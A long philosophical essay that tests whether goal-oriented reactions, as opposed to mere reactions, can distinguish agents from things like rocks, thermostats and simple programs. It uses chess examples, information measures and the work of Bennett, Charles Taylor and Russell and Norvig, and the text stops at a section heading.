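# Goal-oriented reactions and mere reactions: can the difference mark out agents?

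## The pawn mover, the chess engine and the rock

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. Most people would call themselves agents and wouldn't call a rock one, but philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about where the boundary lies and what determines it. One proposal is that agents differ from other things in how they react. Nearly everything reacts to something. Ice melts in the sun, and a dog comes when its owner whistles. On this view, a thing is an agent if its reactions depend on what an event means for some goal, and otherwise it merely reacts.

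The pawn mover is a chess program with a single rule. After each move by the opponent, it advances the leftmost pawn that can legally advance, and it resigns if there is none. An ordinary chess engine selects moves for their prospects of winning. Suppose each program plays Black in two games, and in both games White moves a bishop to g5. In the first game, the diagonal from g5 to the black queen on d8 is open and a white knight guards the bishop, so White threatens to win a queen for a bishop. The engine will typically move the queen away or block the diagonal with a less valuable piece. In the second game, a black pawn on e7 blocks the diagonal, so the bishop threatens nothing and the engine continues with its own plans. The pawn mover advances the leftmost pawn that can advance in both games. This may occasionally block a threat, but only by luck, since the program would have advanced the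 same pawn if there had been no threat.

The third system is a rock. When someone kicks it, it rolls a distance that depends on the force and direction of the kick, the rock's weight and the ground. The rock is more sensitive than the pawn mover in one way, because every small difference in the kick alters its path, while the pawn mover does the same thing after almost any move. So a finely varied response cannot distinguish the engine from the other two. The engine's reply depends on how White's move affects its chances of winning, and the rock seems to have nothing comparable that a kick could help or hinder. A rock that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released is harder to dismiss.

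### The terms and the criterion

A *system* here is anything whose responses are under discussion, from a rock to a person, whether or not it is an agent. A *reaction* is what a system does because of something that happens to it. A *goal* is an outcome that situations can bring nearer or push further away, such as checkmate; no mind needs to picture it. The *goal relation* is what a situation makes helpful or harmful for a stated goal, for instance whether a move threatens the queen. A *mere reaction* depends only on the kind of input, whatever that input means for any goal. A *goal-oriented reaction* changes with the goal relation, even when the kind of input stays the same. "Bishop to g5" is the same kind of input in both games above, but only the engine treats the two cases differently.

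In computer science, a *policy* is the complete rule that assigns a response to every situation a system can meet. Russell and Norvig use a closely related idea, the agent function, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence. The agent function maps every possible history of inputs to an action. In principle, one could write it out as a table. The pawn mover's table would need only one line, but Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. They distinguish the function from the program that implements it. A system's policy likewise describes what the system does from the outside, so two systems could share a policy while working quite differently inside.

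On the relational criterion, a system is an agent if, or only if, its reactions are goal-oriented. The "if" and the "only if" are separate claims. "Only if" makes goal-oriented reactions a necessary condition, which every agent must meet, while "if" makes them a sufficient condition, so that any system with such reactions is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life. They are not sufficient, since both can be present where there is no human life. On the traditional definition of a Cockney, being born within the sound of Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient.

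A system that has goal-oriented reactions but is clearly not an agent would refute the claim that such reactions are sufficient for agency, which is why people bring up thermostats and rocks in bowls. To refute the claim that they are necessary, one needs a clear agent whose reactions are not goal-oriented. A person who blinks when something approaches the eye doesn't qualify, because the same person also plays chess, and the claim is plausible only if it requires just some goal-oriented reactions, or the capacity to have them. Some writers make both claims by definition. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues read agency simply as goal-directedness, or "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction".

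### Reflexive and agentic responses

The researcher and essayist Katja Grace draws much the same distinction between two ways a person might respond to a song that makes them sad. They can stare into space, drift into bittersweet memories, and perhaps cry a little and think less of how their life is going, until a happier song starts. Or they can decide whether they want to be sad just now and change the playlist if they do not, even though the sad music has left them in the mood for more of it. Grace calls the first response reflexive, meaning a relatively automatic reaction to a stimulus. She calls the second agentic, meaning that the person continues to pursue their goals, adjusting for whatever information the stimulus contains.

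She adds that agentic responses very often consist in doing nothing, because few events change what is best to do next. When the bishop is harmless, for example, the engine and the pawn mover both carry on as before, and an observer of that one game could not tell which of them had taken the bishop into account. The observer can see the difference only by comparing that game with the second, where the diagonal is open.

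Grace thinks that reflexive responses can involve explicit thought, not just feeling, and her examples are persuasive. A person who hears an argument against their view may construct a counterargument and send it off. A person watching surprising news may work out its implications and explain them to someone nearby. Both are thinking hard, but not about how to achieve their goals. The amount of reasoning behind a response is therefore a poor guide to whether the response is goal-oriented. Doing an hour of arithmetic to select a pawn would not make the pawn mover any more like the chess engine.

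Her other qualification, that some reflexes result from an earlier agentic response, is harder to square with the criterion. Suppose someone notices that a particular song ruins their day, resolves never to listen to it, and from then on skips it almost automatically. The skip serves a goal, and the goal explains why the habit exists. But if the person would also skip the song on a day when it would do them good, the skip is a mere reaction under the definition above, even though a goal-oriented reaction led to the habit. Whether that history should count is an open question for every habit and for every device that somebody designed for a purpose.

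Grace does not treat reflexive responses as a defect. They take little effort and make people predictable to one another. They can also leave a person stuck, like someone shivering in bed who would be warm in five minutes if they got up to turn on the heater. She offers the two concepts as an approximation, and partly agrees with a friend who thinks they belong to a mistaken worldview.

### Reflex agents and goal-based agents

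Russell and Norvig sort machine designs in a similar way. A *simple reflex agent* selects its action from the current input alone, using rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". In their example, an automated taxi has the rule that if the car in front is braking, the taxi brakes. A *goal-based agent* also has a model, which is stored knowledge of how the world changes and how the agent's own actions affect it, and a description of desirable situations, such as being at the passenger's destination. It uses both to work out what would happen if it took different actions, and selects one that leads to the goal.

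The reflex taxi and the goal-based taxi both brake when the car ahead brakes. The reflex taxi does so because its rule connects brake lights to braking. The goal-based taxi could infer that the lights mean the car ahead will slow down, and that only braking will avoid hitting it. The designs differ in how they adapt when circumstances change. If it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, which changes every behaviour that relies on the estimate, whereas an engineer would have to rewrite many separate rules for the reflex taxi. The reflex taxi also needs new rules for when to turn and when to go straight if the destination changes, while the goal-based taxi needs only the new goal.

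Adding memory to the first design does not by itself turn it into the second. Russell and Norvig also describe reflex agents that keep track of things they cannot currently see. On older cars, a single camera image may not be enough to tell brake lights from other lights, so the taxi compares the image with the previous one and checks whether two red lights at the edges of the vehicle came on together. The comparison improves the reflex, but the program still goes straight from a condition to an action.

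A reflex agent can also do its job perfectly. In the textbook's smallest example, a vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. Suppose it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. Then no other program has a higher expected score, although nothing in this program represents the score or the aim of a clean floor. *Goal-based agents*, a page of University of Oxford course material, describes a similar case, in which a robot ends up cleaning the room because its makers arranged its simple actions so that it would. Good results are therefore weak evidence of goal-oriented reactions, since they may show only that a designer, or evolution, selected a rule that suits the usual conditions.

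Neither of these distinctions is yet a criterion of agency. Grace sorts the responses of people, who are agents whichever way they respond. Russell and Norvig sort designs, all of which they call agents, because they apply the word to anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They accept that a pocket calculator would qualify, and add that the concept of an agent is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents.

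They come much closer to the relational criterion when they ask whether an automated taxi must treat another vehicle as an agent or may treat it as a mere object, like leaves blowing in the wind. They answer that it depends on whether the other vehicle's behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure whose value depends on what the taxi does. A chess opponent meets that test, since it is trying to reach positions that are good for it and bad for the other player. Leaves presumably do not, and the pawn mover is better described by its one rule, even though it sits in the opponent's chair and follows the rules of the game. But the test relies heavily on the phrase "best described", and it leaves open who judges the descriptions and by what standard.

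### What depends on the answer

A test that rocks pass can't mark out agents. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that in a very broad sense agency is "virtually everywhere", because whenever things enter into causal relations they can be said to act on each other. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses the word nearly as widely, and lists the wind, gravity and a lamp among its examples of agents. It therefore needs a second term, "purposive agent", for things that prefer some states of the world to others and act to reach them. It groups the rest as "nature". The question then becomes which agents are purposive, and the textbook treats purposiveness as a modelling assumption, so a dog may be purposive for one application and not for another.

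A criterion can also be too strict. The dominant view in the philosophy of action, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, explains action in terms of intentional action, and ties intentional action closely to acting for a reason. On the usual version, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Davidson held that such states require language, which excludes dogs and chimpanzees and leaves humans as the only agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the view is too demanding when applied to simpler organisms, and describes a rival account of minimal agency that includes bacteria. The relational criterion is appealing partly because it requires neither language nor deliberation, so an animal can meet it by what it does.

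But animals do not pass automatically. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and makes the same plugging movements without it. The behaviour usually protects the eggs, and it looks purposeful as long as the beetle has the ball.

The distinction also matters to biologists. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) calls it fairly uncontroversial that living things are goal-directed. But it takes seriously the worry that talk of agency lets in ideas of design and vitalism, and warns that such talk could derail the search for the mechanisms of life. A criterion stated in terms of responses and goals would at least let researchers test for agency without appealing to a vital force.

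There may also be no single line between agents and non-agents. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning. A motion-sensitive light switch, with its fixed set of responses, sits at the very bottom. A robot vacuum that learns a map of the room is some way up, and so is a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to anchor on a reef. The pawn mover would belong near the light switch. On this view, the relational criterion is better treated as a measure of one dimension of agency than as a test of whether something is an agent. However, Chai and Railton write that the larva is fundamentally different from a grain of sand tossed about by the current, even if the two move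 in a similar pattern. If that is right, we can't tell from their paths alone which one is the agent.

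## What it means for a response to depend on a goal

In the two games with the bishop on g5, White made the same move in different positions. An engine that uses no random numbers always gives the same answer to the same complete position, so if "the same kind of input" means the same complete position, all its replies are mere reactions. Treating every move by the opponent as one kind of input causes the opposite error. A program that pushes one pawn after bishop moves and another after knight moves would seem to respond to threats if White's bishops attack the queen more often than the knights do. The definition of a goal-oriented reaction needs a way of sorting inputs that lies between these extremes.

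In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett separates two ways of grouping what an animal takes in. A sensory kind is defined by the nature of the input alone, such as a particular smell. An evidential kind groups inputs by what they indicate to the animal, such as all the sights, sounds and smells indicating that it could get food by doing something. He divides outputs in the same way. A motor kind groups movements by how they use the muscles, and an instrumental kind groups them by their likely result. We have to sort inputs according to the animal's senses rather than ours. A set of situations may seem to us to share only the fact that some other animal is frightened, but if the animal under study detects one characteristic smell in all of them, they form a sensory kind for it.

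### Three conditions

Let K be the surface kind of the input, described without mention of a goal, such as which piece White has just moved. Let R be the goal relation, such as whether that move threatens the queen, and let A be the response. The description of A should leave the goal out too. "Moves the queen" will do, but "saves the queen" would build success into the description. With respect to a stated goal, a system has goal-oriented reactions when:

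1. A varies with R while K stays fixed.
2. A remains suitable when K varies and R stays fixed.
3. The variation in A serves the goal.

Pursuing the same goal can require different responses in different situations. In chess, Black can block a bishop's attack by putting a piece on the diagonal, but nothing can block a knight's attack, because knights jump. An engine may therefore need to respond differently to the two attacks to handle both well. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Oliver Sourbut's *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2022), writes that a goal-directed entity "varies its actions as necessary" to bring its observations to certain values, and the three conditions specify what "as necessary" means.

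Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, describes a way to test this in an animal. Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. The animal may be escaping from leopards, or it may only be linking a smell to a movement, and we can't tell which from ordinary observation. The experimenter should therefore give the animal different evidence of a leopard and make escape require a different movement. If the animal still gets away, at once or after a few trials to learn, then the generalisation that it escapes from leopards holds where the one linking the smell to the movement fails or doesn't apply. Bennett adds that the experimenter's control is only a convenience, since someone who watched long enough in the wild could collect the same evidence.

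### Four positions and five programs

An invented chess example shows what the conditions measure. K is the piece White has just moved, either a bishop or a knight, and R is whether the black queen is under threat. The four combinations are equally likely. Only a queen move can save a threatened queen, and the leftmost pawn can advance in all four positions.

*Conditional mutual information*, written I(A;R|K), is the amount that R tells us about A, on average, when we already know K. It is a difference between two uncertainties:

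I(A;R|K) = H(A|K) − H(A|K,R)

H(A|K) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know which piece moved, and H(A|K,R) is the uncertainty that remains once we also know whether the queen is under threat. We measure both in bits. If two responses are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and if the response is certain, it is 0. In general, we multiply each response's probability p by −log₂ p and add the results.

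The pawn mover's reply is certain, so both terms are 0 and I(A;R|K) is 0 bits. A second program, the piece watcher, pushes the pawn on the left edge after a bishop move and the pawn on the right edge after a knight move. The piece that White moved fully determines the reply, so I(A;K), the information that K alone gives about A, is 1 bit. Learning about the threat adds no further information about the reply, so I(A;R|K) is again 0.

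Suppose an engine moves the queen when it is under threat and otherwise pushes a pawn. After either a bishop move or a knight move, the two replies are equally likely, so H(A|K) is 1 bit. Learning whether the queen is under threat removes all the uncertainty, so I(A;R|K) is also 1 bit. A "bishop alarm", which moves the queen only when a bishop threatens it, scores 1 bit after bishop moves and 0 after knight moves, an average of 0.5. It violates the condition that the response stay suitable when the surface kind changes.

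The fifth program moves the queen only when the queen is safe, and pushes a pawn when the queen is under threat. Its replies depend on the threat as completely as the engine's do, so I(A;R|K) is also 1 bit, although the program loses the queen every time White threatens it.

| Program | I(A;K), in bits | I(A;R\|K), in bits | Positions in which Black keeps the queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn mover | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
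| Piece watcher | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Engine | 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Bishop alarm | 0.31 | 0.5 | 3 of 4 |
| Contrary program | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 |

The information score cannot distinguish the engine from the contrary program, because it measures dependence and ignores direction. Results alone cannot distinguish the contrary program from the pawn mover, since both keep the queen equally often. One way to test the third condition is to compare each program with a random counterpart that makes the same moves equally often but ignores the threat. The engine moves the queen half the time, so its counterpart would move the queen on a coin toss and keep it in three quarters of cases on average. The engine's rate of keeping the queen is 25 percentage points higher than its counterpart's, the contrary program's is 25 points lower than its counterpart's, and the pawn mover's is the same as its counterpart's.

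The same difficulty arises in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which measures roughly how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right with equal probability. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (1 bit, expressed in natural-logarithm units), and one that goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They also suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random behaviour, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. The sign matters for the relational criterion because a reaction that reliably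 works against a goal isn't oriented towards that goal, though it may be oriented towards a different one. For example, leaving the queen under attack would be the right reply if the aim were to lose it.

The choice of K affects the score as much as the program does. If K were the complete position, it would settle whether the queen is under threat, so R could add nothing and every program would score 0. This is the numerical form of the difficulty about the engine's single answer. Leaving K out causes a different error. Suppose that three quarters of bishop moves threaten the queen and only a quarter of knight moves do. Measuring I(A;R) would then credit the piece watcher with 0.19 bits of sensitivity to threats, all of it due to the correlation between threats and bishops. With K held fixed, the score is correctly 0. But a bad sample of positions can make even the engine score 0. If bishop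 moves always threatened the queen and knight moves never did, the engine would play exactly like a program with the rule "move the queen after any bishop move". An observer who has only ever seen Bennett's animal near leopards that smell faces the same problem. In such cases, a score of 0 shows only that the sample is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, uses a similar formula with a different variable. In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) measure I(A;G|S), how much the action A depends on the goal G in a given state S. They give their programs a new goal in each episode, such as a location to reach. In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the crossbar, the program has to go up the stem whatever its goal, so its action depends on the goal only at the junction. Goyal and colleagues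 train their programs to keep this dependence low, so that the programs follow habits that suit many goals and depart from them only where the reward justifies it. A program trained this way on two-room mazes learned to solve mazes of ten small rooms almost perfectly, while a standard program solved fewer than half. So a program can pursue its goals well even if, in most states, its action would suit any of them.

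However, I(A;G|S) doesn't measure what the relational criterion is about. A chess engine has the same goal in every game, so G never varies, and the engine scores 0 however well it handles threats. R varies from one position to the next even when the goal stays the same. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) proves that the information between action and goal is at least twice the average variance, across goals, of the probability of a chosen set of actions. The same inequality holds with R in place of G. For the engine above, the probability of a queen move is 1 under threat and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 1/4 and the lower bound is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. The true value is 1 bit. For a program that sometimes errs, one could estimate such a bound by counting how often it moves the queen with and without a threat.

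### Charles Taylor's version

Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), proposed a similar idea in order to attack behaviourism, the school of psychology that sought laws linking stimuli to responses and avoided appeals to intentions and beliefs. Behaviourists, as he understood them, saw no difference in principle between an animal's behaviour and any other natural process. Taylor thought there was a difference and that one could state it as a difference in the form of the laws.

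Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, quotes the definition. Let G be the goal, B the behaviour, and S the state of affairs before B. The explanation of B is *teleological*, meaning that it explains the behaviour by its goal, if B occurs because S "was such that it required B for G to come about". S already requires B for G before B occurs, so the future does not act on the past, even though the goal lies in the future and the system may never reach it. Nor is the purpose an extra hidden force that pushes the animal. Taylor therefore held that such explanations are causal and empirically testable. Mechanistic explanations also cite causes but do not mention a goal.

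Taylor's law says that A follows R, since what the situation requires for the goal is one form of the goal relation. But his "because" requires more than a high information score. Suppose a lamp beside the board lights up whenever the black queen is under threat, and a program moves the queen whenever the lamp is on. If K is the piece that White moved, this program gets the full 1 bit and keeps the queen every time. But it moves the queen because the lamp is on, and would still do so if someone wired the lamp to the doorbell instead. To establish Taylor's "because", one also has to separate the lamp from the threat, as Bennett proposes to separate the smell from the leopard, or change what the moves would achieve.

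The word "required" is too strong for many cases. Black can often meet a bishop's threat either by moving the queen or by blocking the diagonal, and then the position requires neither move. Taylor allows for this by distinguishing a weaker and a stronger form of teleological explanation, which Ayers illustrates with a basket that holds an apple, an orange and a banana. If he takes the apple, the goal of getting something to eat explains it only in part, since any of the fruits would have done. But if he has agreed to eat no more apples or oranges, his goal is to get a banana, and that explains why he takes the banana. The stronger form explains more, but a goal narrowed only after seeing the response will fit whatever the system did. The narrower goal therefore needs independent support, such as the agreement about apples and oranges.

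Taylor adds that for human behaviour, "required" has to mean required in the view of the agent. Bennett shows why any such account needs a similar qualification. For any animal and any goal, he writes, he could arrange things so that the animal reaches the goal only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The situation then requires that behaviour, but the animal will not produce it unless something informs it of the arrangement. He therefore restricts the law to facts that the animal has *registered*, a term he chose because it covers simpler cases than belief. Similarly, a chess engine that looks only six moves ahead won't respond to a threat that takes effect ten moves later, but its reactions may still be goal-oriented. The qualification could excuse any failure, however, since one could always say that the system had not registered the relevant fact. To prevent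 this, an observer needs evidence, independent of the failure, of what the system can register, such as how far ahead the engine looks or how far away an animal can smell a leopard.

### Rewriting the law without the goal

One can rewrite any law of Taylor's kind without mentioning a goal by describing in physical terms every situation in which S requires B for G, and listing the response to each. The list makes exactly the same predictions as the law and seems to eliminate the goal. *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, a set of lecture notes, attributes a similar strategy to several empiricist philosophers, who sought to make goal descriptions respectable by replacing them with equivalent mechanistic ones. The notes point out that this strategy assumes a goal description is legitimate only if it has such an equivalent. That assumption needs an argument, since the equivalence of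 two descriptions is not in itself a reason to discard one rather than the other.

In simple cases, there is a reason to replace a goal description with one that mentions no goal. Bennett considers the claim that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees. We could instead say that its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. This description is no longer than the original, covers the same events, and uses concepts that apply far more widely, so Bennett concludes that it should prevail and that the goal description is false. The rewriting objection therefore succeeds against the thermostat. It would also succeed against the pawn mover, whose single rule doesn't mention a goal.

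The physiologist Denis Noble pressed the objection about animals. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (2022), he recalls criticising Taylor's book in 1967 because it seemed to allow a difference in behaviour with no corresponding difference in the nervous system. Taylor replied that there need be no such gap. Even if the behavioural states B1, B2, B3 match the neural states E1, E2, E3 one for one, the neural series may still look disordered as an explanation of what the animal does, while the behavioural series shows a clear pattern. Noble found the reply very interesting, but answered that the validity of goal explanations then becomes a conceptual issue, not an empirical one.

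Taylor concedes in reply that a complete list exists but denies that it makes the goal redundant. This is more convincing for chess than for thermostats. Positions in which Black must save the queen have no arrangement of pieces in common. The attacker may be a bishop, a rook or a knight, and the right answer may be a retreat, a block or a capture. Suppose a programmer writes the rule "if a white bishop is on g5 and f6 and e7 are empty, move the queen". It handles the original example and passes the first condition if K is "bishop to g5", but it is only one line of the list. The programmer would need another for a bishop on h4, more for rooks and knights, and exceptions for positions in which Black should ignore the threat and give immediate checkmate. The rule "do what keeps the queen, unless something better is available" covers all these cases.

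Bennett turns this into a rule for choosing between the two kinds of description: a goal explanation is legitimate only if it unites a class of inputs and outputs that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. A mechanistic generalisation, in his sense, links a sensory kind of input to a motor kind of output, allowing for a few adjustable quantities. So running one program doesn't disqualify an engine, as long as no surface feature unites the positions to which it responds. But if one fairly simple mechanism ties the movement of a chameleon's tongue to the location of a fly, Bennett thinks we should stop describing the chameleon as pursuing a goal, even though it seems to be. He quotes the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's objection that it is implausible for an animal to lose its claim to intentions merely because it has only one way of catching flies. Bennett answers that an animal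 that made one movement in response to a wide variety of clues would still count as pursuing a goal, and that one movement in response to one kind of stimulus never looked much like the pursuit of a goal. He accepts that the line is fuzzy, since there are many cases between one mechanism and thousands.

A description can be shorter without explaining anything. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, which are all and only the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. But Joe hates each city for a separate reason, and the match is a coincidence. The generalisation about wards sums up his hatreds but gives no reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he comes across. A goal might likewise sum up an animal's reactions without explaining them. On Bennett's view, the goal explains them only if it supports predictions about clues and movements that nobody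 has yet observed in that animal.

The list is weakest here, because a record of what an engine did in a thousand observed positions has no entry for a new one. A complete list would have that entry, but nobody could observe every chess position, so we would have to fill in the missing entries by working out which moves serve the goal. The post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* makes prediction in new circumstances the mark of a goal-directed system. It excludes "follow this particular policy" from the goals that count, though it admits it has no theory of where to draw that line. Covrigaru and Lindsay's *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (1991) similarly lists robustness among the signs of autonomy, meaning the ability to survive in situations too varied for anyone to have planned a response to each in advance.

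Prediction also makes part of the dispute empirical, contrary to what Noble's answer suggests. An observer can fit a goal and a set of surface rules to the same thousand positions and see which better predicts the engine's behaviour in the next thousand. If the surface rules predict as well and are no more complicated, the goal is redundant, as it is for the thermostat. If the rules fail to predict behaviour that the goal predicts correctly, the behaviour contains a pattern that the rules missed. Whether to call that pattern "teleological" may still be a conceptual question.

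The observer also needs some reason to expect the pattern to continue, and Bennett identifies two. The first is that evolution may have kept an animal's many food-getting mechanisms because they got it food, in which case it has probably kept others that do the same. A designer who built in the mechanisms for that purpose would give the same assurance. The second is that the animal may learn from experience, dropping methods that stop working and picking up new ones. Either reason is enough. Bennett describes an animal for which neither holds, because its food-getting mechanisms all arose through one freak mutation and it cannot learn. "It seeks food" would be true of everything anyone had seen the animal do, but would give no reason to expect it to go after food the next time.

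## Why a rock rolling into a bowl seems to pass

A rock in a bowl has no evolved or learned ways of reaching the bottom, yet it meets all three conditions for goal-oriented reactions. Suppose someone moves a rock two inches from the bottom of a smooth bowl, to the left or right with equal probability, and lets go. The stated goal is for the rock to be at the bottom. K is the rock's distance from the bottom, R is the side the bottom is on, and A is the direction the rock rolls.

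If we know only the distance, either direction is equally likely, so H(A|K) is 1 bit. Once we also know which side the bottom is on, we know which way the rock will roll, so I(A;R|K) is 1 bit, the same as the engine's score. The response also stays suitable when K varies, since a rock on the left rolls right from one inch or from four. The variation serves the goal too. A random counterpart that rolled left and right equally often would head for the bottom half the time, while the rock does so every time, a gain of 50 percentage points. The engine gained only 25 because the queen was safe in half of the chess positions, where any reply would have kept it.

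This result leads to an argument against the claim that goal-oriented reactions are sufficient for agency:

1. A system is an agent if its reactions are goal-oriented.
2. Its reactions are goal-oriented if they meet the three conditions for some goal.
3. Any outcome that situations can bring nearer or push further away can serve as the goal, whether or not any mind pictures it.
4. "The rock is at the bottom of the bowl" is such an outcome, and the rock meets the three conditions for it.
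5. So the rock is an agent.
6. Most things tend towards some state, and an observer can name that state as their goal. So most things are agents, and the criterion fails to mark agents out.

This is the *trivialisation problem*, the objection that one can find a suitable goal for any system, so everything passes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised it using the example of a lectern, which one could say wants to stay where it is. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau discusses a version he calls the equilibrium problem. Pendulums and marbles in bowls settle into a steady state and return to it after a push, as many living things do. Bedau looks for a condition that would exclude the pendulums and marbles.

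Ernest Nagel, the philosopher of science who did most to develop this kind of account, conceded that if we called all these systems goal-directed, the label would fit nearly every process and so "would not be differentiating". Bedau adds that it would also misdescribe breakdowns. If a thermostat set to 68 degrees slips and starts to hold the room at 80, we would call it faulty. But if every steady state is a goal, the thermostat is working perfectly towards a goal of 80.

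Bennett's rule for choosing between descriptions excludes the rock, because "it rolls whichever way the ground slopes down" covers everything the rock does without mentioning a goal. Like the lamp beside the chessboard, the slope is a surface feature that happens to match what the goal requires. But the same rule excludes thermostats, and possibly chameleons. Anyone who wants to include them while excluding the rock needs a further condition.

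### The planet that prefers gravity

In 2009, Silas Barta made a similar argument about planets. Anna Salamon had proposed asking why anyone would design an agent that uses the concepts "could" and "should", and Barta asked what it would mean for a system not to use them. He argued that a planet could go elsewhere if other bodies had different masses and positions, and that it acts on a preference for moving as the laws of motion and gravitation require. He also suggested that every system lowers its free energy as far as its surroundings allow, much as water runs downhill but stays in a basin even when there is lower ground beyond it.

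Vladimir Nesov replied that something with a preference must be able to fail to satisfy it. If a planet hits the Earth, that does not show it preferred to, since it may have been unable to do anything else. Even if it wanted to be a whale, its orbit would look the same. Nesov added that physicists can often describe a motion as the one that makes some quantity as large or as small as the circumstances allow. But the same motion does this for many different quantities, under different constraints, so there is no reason to single out one of them as what the planet prefers.

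When a rock rests at the bottom of a round bowl, many quantities are at their lowest, including its height, the square of its height, its potential energy and its distance from the middle. We could say that the rock prefers to be low, to be central or to have little potential energy, and its resting place would fit each description equally well.

Nesov's point shows that we can't infer that a planet prefers to minimise a quantity just because it does minimise it. But this doesn't separate planets from people, because a person's actions also maximise many functions at once, including the function "do what this person does". His whale example also suggests that we couldn't tell from a planet's orbit alone that the planet has no preferences.

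Barta's planet is a weaker example than the rock. A planet cannot fail to move as gravitation requires, so no situation brings that outcome closer or pushes it further away, and it isn't a goal under the third premise. The rock, however, can fail to be at the bottom of the bowl, for example when someone has just picked it up.

### Control by feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose a respectable scientific concept that applies to both animals and machines. Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to help anti-aircraft guns by predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

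Rosenblueth and colleagues first divide behaviour into active, where the object supplies the energy, and passive, where the energy comes from the immediate input or stays outside the object. They give a thrown object as an example of passive behaviour. The rock is presumably passive too, since its energy comes from whoever lifted it up the side of the bowl.

They then divide active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something else. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but deny that it makes every machine purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way without heading for any final condition, and people can fire a gun at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful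 in itself.

A system that merely reacts can easily meet the energy condition. One of Bedau's imagined pendulums has a steel bob and hangs above a battery-powered electromagnet. If we count the battery as part of the system, some of the energy is internal, but the bob still just settles above the magnet.

Their main condition is negative feedback, in which the object's present distance from the goal controls its behaviour and signals from the goal hold back movements that would overshoot it. The usual illustration is a thermostat. It does not appear in the 1943 essay, although Ralph Barton Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had discussed thermostats and steam-engine governors in 1917. With the settings from Bennett's example, a simple thermostat works as follows:

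1. The room loses heat and cools.
2. A strip of two metals bends, because one metal shrinks more than the other.
3. At 66 degrees the strip touches a contact and completes a circuit, which starts the furnace.
4. The furnace warms the room, and the warmer air bends the strip back.
5. At 70 degrees the strip leaves the contact, which breaks the circuit and stops the furnace.

The feedback is negative because the furnace's own heat eventually shuts the furnace off. If an installer put the contact on the other side of the strip, the feedback would be positive, because the furnace would start when the room was warm and keep running as the room grew hotter.

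The rock is harder to exclude than one might expect. Let x be its small horizontal distance from the bottom of a bowl with radius r, let m be its mass and let g be the strength of gravity. The force that acts on it is roughly

F = −mgx/r

The minus sign means the force always points back towards the bottom, and the force doubles when the distance doubles. Engineers use the same formula for a basic type of controller, whose output is a constant times the error, with the sign reversed. If "controlled by the margin of error" means only this, the rock has negative feedback.

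The rock has no signal that could be wrong about where the bottom of the bowl is. The thermostat has such a signal in its metal strip, whose state stands in for the temperature of the room. Someone can fool or disconnect the strip while everything else goes on working. If a match is held under it, the furnace will stay off in a freezing room. Henry Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. In this sense, the thermostat also controls the strip's reading and affects the room only through it.

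The two can also fail in different ways. A rock released in a bowl can't roll higher up the far side than its starting point, because it has no energy of its own to add. A machine with its own energy can overcorrect. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe one that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, turns back too sharply and misses by more each time. They compare it with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings wider and wider as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

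### Richard Taylor's objections

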